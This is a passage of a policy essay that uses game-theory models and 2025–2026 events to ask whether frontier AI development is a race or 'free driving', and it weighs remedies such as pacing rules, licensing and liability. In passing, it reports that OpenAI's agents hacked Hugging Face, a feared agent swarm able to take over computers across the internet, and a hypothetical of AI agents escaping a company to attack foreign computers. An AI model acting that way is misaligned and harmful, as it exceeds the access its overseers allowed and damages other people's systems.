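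Cuts in emissions add up across polluters, but restraint in publishing a dangerous AI model does not add up across developers. If nine of ten equal polluters stop, emissions fall by 90%, whereas if nine of ten developers refuse to publish the model and the tenth publishes it, everybody can still get it. This is a reason not to treat too much AI as just too little restraint, in the way that too much carbon is too little abatement.

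### The case for free driving

AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, came close to comparing AI with geoengineering. It used Barrett's method of sorting global public goods by whose effort counts. Cutting emissions depends on the total effort of all countries, while deflecting an asteroid needs only a "single best effort", because one country can do it for everybody. Barrett put geoengineering in the "single best effort" class, and AI Impacts added the technical work of making superintelligence safe. It put the political problem of keeping countries from taking the benefits for themselves under "mutual restraint", alongside nuclear non-proliferation.

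People would welcome a single actor's effort to deflect an asteroid because they all want that result. The same power to act for everybody makes an actor a free driver when some people don't want the result. Deploying a dangerous AI system could work this way, since it takes only one developer.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) suggests how much one developer could matter. It models three labs, any of which could cause a catastrophe that destroys the value of all three. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if all three race and 6% if a common rule slows them all. Gan's formula implies that if two labs slowed to the common pace and the third kept racing, the chance would be about 40%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, not a forecast. But if the risks from different labs do add up in this way, a single lab that keeps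 racing can leave more than half of the original risk in place.

Free driving explains motive less well. A free driver acts because it wants the result, but the third lab might have been racing only to beat the other two. If so, it could have stopped when they did.

### The case for a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of an AI race, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise.

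Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at $1-e$, and a disaster at 0, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nobody's abilities, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But the team would have won anyway $1/n$ of the time, and in those cases the cut adds $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

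$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the danger disappears.

Knowing more about each other makes the teams less careful. If abilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team and $e$ is the enmity between teams. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.8 ahead accepts a 20% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.2 ahead accepts 80%. Making abilities public raises the average risk for two teams from 50% to 67%.

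Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time and respond to what they see the other doing. Hidden progress makes it harder for them to stay at a safe pace, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its level of safety only once, so no team can respond to a rival's choice. Fudenberg and Koh's version seems closer to an industry in which the same companies keep releasing new models.

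### Would the keenest actor go ahead alone?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take risks only to beat a rival, so when $e$ is zero, every team takes full precautions. Weitzman's free driver would act even without a rival. A fairly good way to tell a race from free driving is therefore to ask whether the keenest actor would go ahead if it were certain that nobody else would.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of an actor that would build superintelligence only because a rival might. Suppose the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control of any superintelligence it builds, with human survival at stake. It also expects a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it were certain that China would not, it would have no reason to take the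 10% risk.

Now consider a simple game of free driving. Country A gains 6 by building an AI system, whatever B does, and B loses 3. A builds. B can promise to hold back, but the promise changes nothing, because A was never afraid of B. Only a restraint on A can protect B. (The restraint might not benefit the two of them combined, since A gains more than B loses. If there were three countries like B, their losses would add up to 9 and outweigh A's gain.)

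In the second game, both countries can build, and each receives the following payoff:

| Its choice | The other waits | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 6 | 2 |
| Wait | 7 | −3 |

If A expects B to wait, A does best to wait too, since 7 is more than 6. If A expects B to build, A does best to build, since 2 is more than −3. The same is true for B, so there are two stable outcomes: both wait or both build. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Mutual promises to wait can hold because neither country gains by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own.

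It still requires a lot of trust. If A thinks B will wait with probability $q$, it should wait when

$$7q-3(1-q)>6q+2(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must be more than 83%.

If each country's payoff when both wait is 4 instead of 7, assurance no longer works. If B waits, A gets 6 by building and only 4 by waiting. If B builds, A still does better by building. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries build and get 2 each, although they would have had 4 each if both had waited. A penalty of more than 2 for building would make mutual waiting stable again, and a penalty of more than 5 would make waiting the better choice whatever the other country did.

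A player in the prisoner's dilemma, like a free driver, would build even if it were certain that nobody else would. But the player prefers both sides waiting to both building, so it has a reason to accept a rule that binds everyone. The free driver in the first game has no such reason, because it loses 6 under any rule that stops it. The prisoner's dilemma is a case of free riding on restraint, since each side wants the other to hold back while it builds.

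### What turns one game into the other?

Which game fits AI depends mostly on whether building alone is better than waiting together. *Why AGI is not like climate change (2025)* argues that building alone will always seem better for AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks. Overfishing and pollution also begin as prisoner's dilemmas, but their damage accumulates visibly. Nobody gains by cheating once the fish are gone, and countries that meet year after year can punish cheaters, so cooperation eventually becomes the best choice. By contrast, AI capability does not run out with use, the race may have only one round, and a rival's lead or safety failures are hard to see.

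*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) also concludes that every AI developer does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. Dasdan cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on limiting such weapons. That shows how fast enemies can escalate, but a drone mainly harms the other side, whereas the case for restraint in AI is that an uncontrolled system could also harm the country that built it.

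Katzke and Futerman think this shared danger makes the race a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. The usual argument for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They reply that, if so, winning would be worth much less than it seems. A rival might start a war to prevent it, losing control of something that powerful could be fatal, and whoever ran the project could seize power at home.

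In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each side should therefore hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do so, compared with 83% in the game above. Both are assurance games, but restraint could survive very poor inspections in this one and would need good inspections in the game above. The payoffs in both games are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

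The risk of disaster can change the game by itself. Suppose building alone is worth 10 to a country if it goes well and −30 if the developer loses control. At a 10% risk, building alone is worth 6 on average, more than the 4 the country gets if both wait. At a 20% risk it is worth only 2, so a country that expects the other to wait should wait as well. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) similarly finds that cooperation can become stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also suggests that adding shared dangers to the game could create conditions for cooperation. Even *Why AGI is not like climate change* concedes that the dilemma lasts only while both sides believe they can race and win.

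Fudenberg and Koh work out how large the risk must be for two firms. When it is low, racing is an equilibrium and a steady joint pace is not. When it is high, the reverse is true. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If the firms start level at the edge of what is safe, racing together forever pays them less than keeping pace with safety research when

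$$\lambda>(1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the effective yearly rate of disaster from racing, $g$ is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and $\alpha-\beta$ is how fast each firm's profit grows when both race. If profits would grow by 40% a year and safety research moves at three quarters of top speed, the threshold is 10% a year. This is very high for a danger to the whole world because the firms in the model lose only their future profits in a disaster.

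*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a reason to doubt that fear will stop a race already under way. If a rival is going to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, a country faces the same disaster whether it deploys or waits. The harm from the disaster then cancels out of the decision, and only the prize for being first remains. The argument follows from its assumptions, but they leave little room for restraint to help. If every extra developer adds risk, as in Gan's model, or if a delay gives safety researchers more time, waiting reduces the danger and the harm no longer cancels out completely.

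Two rival states may have different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states of unequal ability, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In one of its four possible worlds, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. The weaker state would race even if it were certain that the leader would not, so it meets the test for a free driver. But unlike a country cooling its own climate, it wants supremacy over a rival.

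Differing beliefs about risk can have the same effect. A developer that sees almost no danger may build regardless of what its rivals do. A more worried developer, which would have waited if everyone else had, may then build too. In this way, the unilateralist's curse could start a race among people who would all have preferred to avoid one.

### Cooling replaces cooling, but AI spurs AI

The contrast with geoengineering is clearest in how others respond to the first move. Take the formulas by Heyen and colleagues and a country that wants 2.0 °C of cooling. If other countries already provide $G$ degrees, its best contribution is

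$$g=0.8\,(2.0-G).$$

Acting alone, a country would cool the planet by 1.6 °C. If a neighbour provides 1 °C of cooling, it adds only 0.8 °C. One country's cooling brings a second country with the same goal closer to it, so the second has less reason to act. Countries that dislike the cooling might respond, but they would do so by warming the planet, not by cooling it further.

An AI developer wants to be ahead of its rivals, so their progress cannot substitute for its own. When a competitor releases a better model, the developer's own model loses value, and the developer has more reason to hurry. By speeding up in response, it adds to the total effort instead of cancelling out the competitor's.

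*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk? (2022)* describes how this could become a feedback loop. One actor takes more risk to get ahead, its competitors must do the same or drop out, and their response gives the first actor a reason to take even more.

People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to their choices. In one of the fullest statistical models, however, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players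 who fell behind also tended to take more risks.

The researchers looked for these patterns after the data did not support their original hypotheses, so other teams need to repeat the result. Each player risked a setback that would affect only them, so the experiment is better evidence about rivalry than about a shared catastrophe.

Labs do not always respond to a rival's progress. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab can lead its rivals to slow down, speed up or do nothing, depending on the size of the prize for winning.

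### Which description fits which activity?

Free-riding fits safety research best. A method for controlling advanced AI would protect everyone, and a company that publishes one helps competitors that spent nothing on it. AI Impacts was more hopeful, expecting that without a race, some government would probably make a serious attempt to solve the problem because one country's solution could serve the whole world. But a solution protects people only if the developers of dangerous systems adopt it, including any it would slow down.

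Racing can also use up some of the benefit of requiring more safety work. In Gan's main scenario, labs put 5% of their computing into safety. If all of them had to put in 25%, they would raise the share they use for new capabilities from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4%.

Restraint looks like either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that holds back alone bears the full burden and gains little. If one of Gan's three labs slowed to the common pace, the other two would still put 35% of their computing into new capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. Slowing one lab would achieve just 27% of the improvement from slowing all three. In Barrett's classification, mutual restraint needs no cost sharing but is hard to enforce. A racing lab may still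 be easier to persuade than a free driver, because it may give up only its chance of beating the others, while the free driver has to give up something it wants for its own sake.

Free driving describes open release well. One developer can publish a model's weights for everyone, and other developers can't take them back. A developer might even find publishing more attractive if it were certain that nobody else would publish, since it would then offer the only open model of its kind.

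Gan, however, finds that openness could end the race. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the risk that its own research added. The labs would then slow down to the common pace without any rule requiring it. This result holds only if every lab publishes everything at once and does no private research. Gan's analysis also leaves out foreign rivals and counts only the danger of losing control of AI, not the danger that criminals will download a model and misuse it. A lone developer that publishes one powerful model creates that risk of misuse without ending the race.

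The first deployment of a new and dangerous system has features of both a race and free driving. One developer can cause the harm, but fear of a rival may be why it moves so soon. Gan tries to separate these influences by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. The smallest acceptable reduction in cumulative hazard is

$$r+(N-1)\,r+\kappa\,(N-1)\,\pi,$$

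where $r$ is the monthly discount rate and $N$ is the number of labs. The first term is ordinary impatience. The second arises because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others. The third is the contest, which grows with the size of the prize ($\pi$) and with how much an early arrival helps to win it ($\kappa$). In the main scenario these come to 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5%, so the contest seems to matter far more than the other two.

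Racing labs would take 18 months to go from AI that can automate their engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while labs under a common rule would take 69 months. Without the race, labs that still ignored the harm to others would take 55 months. The chance of catastrophe would then be 12%, much closer to the 6% under the common rule than to the 75% in the race.

But much of this result is built into the model, because Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing into new capabilities and then made the contest strong enough to produce that share. The contest also accounts for less of the extra risk if the other influence is removed first, because the two multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, it accounts for 44%.

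Gan's model also leaves out the money that labs earn from customers along the way, which gives them a reason to build even without a rival. It omits the losses of everyone outside the labs too, and counting these would make the ignored harm far larger. Rivalry may still be the main reason AI is developing so fast, but free driving probably matters more than these figures suggest.

### What did developers do in 2025 and 2026?

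The behaviour of the leading companies mostly fits a race. By late September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all supported slowing AI down. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board oversight committee. It has no penalties and no provisions on speed.

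Companies that want to slow down together but fear doing so alone might behave this way. The accord also fits the free-rider account of safety, because under a joint promise no signatory has to provide safety alone. Without penalties, though, each can still do less than its share.

It is harder to tell whether these companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because a company in either one would want everybody to slow down. Six companies passed up an opportunity to reassure one another about speed, which counts slightly against the assurance game. But an agreement among competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, and it would not have bound developers elsewhere. Roussel and colleagues report that in autumn 2025, within weeks of a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to build it, with more than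 $53 billion of investment. An American company could therefore reasonably doubt that everyone else would wait.

A developer that publicly calls for restraint may still be a free driver. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. A leading developer might support rules that hold back its competitors while expecting to continue its own work.

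Open releases also continued. Mistral published Large 4 a few weeks after the calls to slow down, and did not need agreement from any company that had made them. This fits free driving if the model went beyond what was already available.

Whether AI is better described as a race or as free driving depends on whether a developer would still build if it were certain that all the others would stop. No leading developer has ever been in that position, but customer demand hints that one would. People pay for better models whether or not a rival is close behind, and a developer expecting a profit of $20 billion would have good reason to build even with no competitors. It would probably build more slowly, which could matter a great deal if safety researchers used the extra time well.

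## Would the remedies for free driving work for AI?

A developer that would build advanced AI even without competitors needs outside restraint, as a free driver does. The rules proposed for solar geoengineering mostly assume that governments can undo a mistake. Nobody can recall published model weights, so a rule on publishing them has to take effect before release. Governments do have one advantage with AI, because most developers are companies, which courts and regulators can control far more easily than they can control a foreign state.

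### What would countries vote on?

Weitzman's assembly would vote on one number, the amount of cooling. For AI, countries could vote on how much computing power developers may use, how capable their models may be, or what people may use the models for.

Computing power is the easiest to check, because chips and data centres are physical objects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants a long slowdown.

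But a fixed cap gets looser as algorithms improve. If training becomes $a$ times as efficient each year, a cap of $K$ operations has to fall to

$$K_t=\frac{K}{a^t}$$

after $t$ years just to keep capability where it was. If efficiency tripled every year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ within three years. In Weitzman's assembly, a failed motion leaves the level of cooling unchanged. Here, the real level would rise whenever the voters did nothing. Cautious countries could keep up, since a quarter of the votes would be enough to lower the cap, but only if the assembly met often. Capping research rather than the size of training runs would help, because it would also slow the search for better algorithms.

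Measured capability is closer to what people fear. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. But one model can be excellent at medicine and another at hacking, so countries may not agree on which is more capable. Developers also can't fully measure a model's abilities until they have trained it, and by then someone could steal it.

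Limits on use would be more flexible. A government could allow a model to help doctors but not to design its own successor. These limits depend on somebody controlling the model, though, so they would work much better for hosted models than for open ones.

### A vote cannot recall a published model

Suppose the five nations in the first example vote on a scale of AI capability and want levels of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 20. With $\lambda$ at 3/4, they settle on 2, for a total loss of 8.25. A company in nation D then publishes the weights of a model at level 8. Nations A, B and C have 60% of the votes between them, far more than the 25% they need to order a reduction. But if they vote for level $v$ and the best published model has capability $w$, the level they get is

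$$y=\max(v,w).$$

It stays at 8, and the total loss is 15.75. The vote could still have some effect, because governments could forbid large data centres to run the model, but they could not stop people from running it on their own equipment.

This makes the decision to publish more serious than a decision to start cooling. Suppose a model would do good worth $b$ a year with probability $p$, and would otherwise do harm worth $d$ a year, and that a year of testing would show which. If the developer could withdraw the model after that year, publishing at once would beat waiting when $pb>(1-p)d$. If the model instead stays in use for $T$ years whatever happens, the condition is

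$$pb>(1-p)\,dT.$$

If the benefits and harms are equal and the period is ten years, the developer would need to be 91% sure that the model was safe, instead of 50%. An assembly might reasonably demand a larger majority for open release than Weitzman wanted for cooling. The case for waiting is weaker if testing would miss the danger, or if somebody else is about to publish a similar model.

### A ban on superintelligence

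The closest thing in AI to the solar non-use agreement is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures by November, the AI Safety Newsletter reported. The solar campaign would also end public funding and outdoor experiments, whereas the superintelligence ban would not affect existing AI.

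As with solar geoengineering, the signatures that matter most are those of people who could otherwise go ahead. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter supporting a ban on what the major AI companies were trying to build, but that no leader of an AI company had signed it as of October 2025. The leaders of all the major companies had signed an earlier statement that emphasized the risk of extinction but asked for no restrictions.

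A treaty would also need a precise definition of superintelligence, and the US government has made the word less precise. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that US government documents would call all AI "super intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). A ban on "super intelligence" could then seem to cover even simple AI tools, such as spelling checkers.

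Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland suggests modeling the deal on Plan A, which relies on monitoring large computing clusters, or Plan S, a draft treaty from November 2025. Under Plan S, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and verify the limits by tracking chips. If China refused to negotiate a slowdown and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

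Governments could help enforce such a treaty through chip makers, much as they might use aerospace companies to enforce limits on solar geoengineering. Few companies can make the best chips, so a small group of governments could control the supply. But that control would weaken as developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that, even without a treaty, the precautionary principle and the human right to life already oblige states to regulate AI that might cause extinction. Like the Amsterdam group that opposes geoengineering, they hold that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction. But they start from the claim that the risk is "non-zero", which is true of many things that nobody bans. The duty would be easier to defend if it depended on evidence that the risk was substantial. The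 duty also leaves open how strict the rules should be, so a government could claim to meet it with rules that did very little.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

Horton and colleagues wanted the two superpowers to start talking about solar geoengineering before either had a programme to defend. The two are now talking about AI, but both have already invested heavily in it.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which the White House called it the "Super Intelligence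 Dialogue" and China called it the "AI Dialogue". But neither leader wanted to slow down, and both had rebuffed recent calls from American technology companies to do so.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks. They would share methods for testing AI and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

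Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on security risks and for AI to always remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for safety, which remains unconfirmed.

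None of these commitments limits how capable AI may become. They are closer to the Outer Space Treaty's duty to consult than to the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. The incident channel could still be valuable. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation might persuade China that the attack was an accident.

A stronger deal would have to address AI chips. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over the chips and American export controls were still unresolved in Shenzhen. Those controls help the United States stay ahead, which makes slowing down less risky for it. But they also give China a reason to refuse any limit that would hold both countries at their current positions.

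A wider treaty looks even less likely. At the same summit, Trump opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### The proposals to pace AI

The most detailed plans for restraint in 2026 came from inside the AI companies. On 28 July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

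The letter initially had 1,224 signatures and later 1,324. The programmer Simon Willison lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

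Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for developers to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Second, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

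The September plan had three steps:

- Developers would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

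Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace. Altman agreed with Amodei, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the general direction.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law that would make such restraint compulsory. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

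The law would also require a company that trained a significantly more capable model to wait, perhaps 60–90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait would give evaluators time to find problems before the company used the model to help build its successor.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait on its own. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

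Lifland's estimates suggest that these measures would buy little time:

| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row rests on the generous assumption that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The estimates are highly uncertain, but even a delay several times as long would fall far short of the many years Lifland thinks safety research needs. Amodei is more hopeful, and wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

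The plan's 90-day wait and its power to block training also address different problems. The wait suits companies in a race, because each loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. It would do little about a free driver, a developer that wants to build a dangerous model for its own sake, since that developer could wait 90 days and carry on. The power to block training would stop such a developer.

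The proposals may also hold a lesson for solar geoengineering. In *When Governance Lags*, Peterson and Nicholson (2026) introduce a series in which the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering looks to gene editing, carbon removal and AI for guidance. They chose AI to illustrate the pursuit of security and the exercise of restraint. They think governance is more likely to be ready if it has legitimate authority, monitoring exposes unilateral action, and the public is involved early enough to influence the direction. AI companies began asking for embedded evaluators only after they had spent billions of dollars and their models were helping to build new ones. Nobody has a geoengineering fleet yet, so governments could still agree on inspections before anyone has an interest in protecting one.

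### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that big developers could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

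Fixed costs do fall harder on small companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would add about 0.1% to the computing bill of a company that spends $40 billion, but 50% to the bill of a start-up that spends $100 million. A law could avoid this by exempting smaller developers, and Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier companies. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. An exemption based on size could cover a small company that publishes a dangerous model.

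The charge fits the waiting period less well. The wait would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would mostly slow the leaders and give start-ups time to catch up. A company trying only to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for that rule.

Sacks also argued in September that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic's six-week delay shows this is partly true. But a company that slows down alone may just lose its lead, and in Gan's model it achieves only about a quarter of the safety improvement that all three labs could achieve together.

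Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but doubts that Amodei should decide what it contains. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed the slowdown. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern is sincere. That objection is a good reason to give the decisions to a public agency, and the November plan moves in that direction. By early December, though, Congress had passed no new law, and the companies had signed only the voluntary White House accord.

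### Licensing developers

A national licence would require a developer to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. This remedy is well suited to controlling companies because a government can inspect a company's offices, fine it or cut off its data centre's electricity without another country's agreement. An AI developer also can't move a data centre as easily as Make Sunsets moved its balloons from Mexico to Nevada.

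The United States has already held back some models without a general licensing law. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. The government can therefore restrain the country's leading AI companies when it wants to.

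Licensing also helps with the unilateralist's curse, because an optimistic developer would have to convince somebody else. In the earlier example of ten developers with a 5% chance of error each, the chance that at least one deployed a dangerous model was 40%. Suppose a regulator has to approve the model too, and independently has a 10% chance of making the same mistake. The chance falls to 4%. But if three of the ten developers are in countries without licensing, it is

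$$1-0.95^3\,\bigl(0.9+0.1\times0.95^7\bigr)\approx17\%,$$

and most of the remaining danger comes from those three.

A regulator that relied on the developers' own tests would be more likely to repeat their mistakes. A regulator might also be too cautious, or approve a dangerous model because its government wanted the model for military use. The government would then be the free driver, and its licensing system could not restrain it. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland still expects disputed judgments, because the science of assessing AI risk is weak, but would rather the government made them than the companies.

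### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability would make a developer compensate the people its model hurts, so that it took their losses into account. The developer in the earlier example would accept a 40% risk of a $10 trillion disaster for a profit of $20 billion, when the world should accept only 0.7%. To make the developer that careful, a court would have to be able to take

$$\frac{\$20\text{ billion}}{0.007}\approx\$2.9\text{ trillion}$$

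from it after a disaster, nearly 60 times the $50 billion it could lose before going bankrupt.

If it were liable for the full $10 trillion, it would refuse any risk above 0.2%, because it would bear all the harm while its customers received most of the benefit. It would therefore reject some projects that were good for the world.

Compulsory insurance could solve part of the problem by replacing the developer's estimate of the risk with the insurers' estimate, which ordinary liability does not do. Suppose the developer must buy $2.9 trillion of cover, and the insurers put the risk of a disaster at 1%. The premium would be at least $29 billion, more than the expected profit, so the developer would stop even if it believed its model was perfectly safe. If the insurers put the risk at 0.5%, a premium of $14.5 billion would let it continue.

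But no private insurer could pay out trillions of dollars. Tran notes that governments sometimes act as insurers of last resort for nuclear accidents, but questions whether the public should insure the risks of private AI companies. Unless the government charged a realistic premium, it would be subsidizing the risk. Tran also considers pooled compensation funds and strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

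Amodei prefers to keep the existing rules, under which companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He adds that obeying safety regulations should not protect companies from being sued, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under these rules, the victims of an accident would still bear the loss if the developer had taken reasonable care. Carelessness is also hard to prove when nobody fully understands why a model acted as it did.

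Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is too weak to ensure safety by itself. Foreign victims might not know which country's law applied. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody alive to sue, so liability can affect that risk only by making developers more careful about smaller accidents.

### The case against restraint

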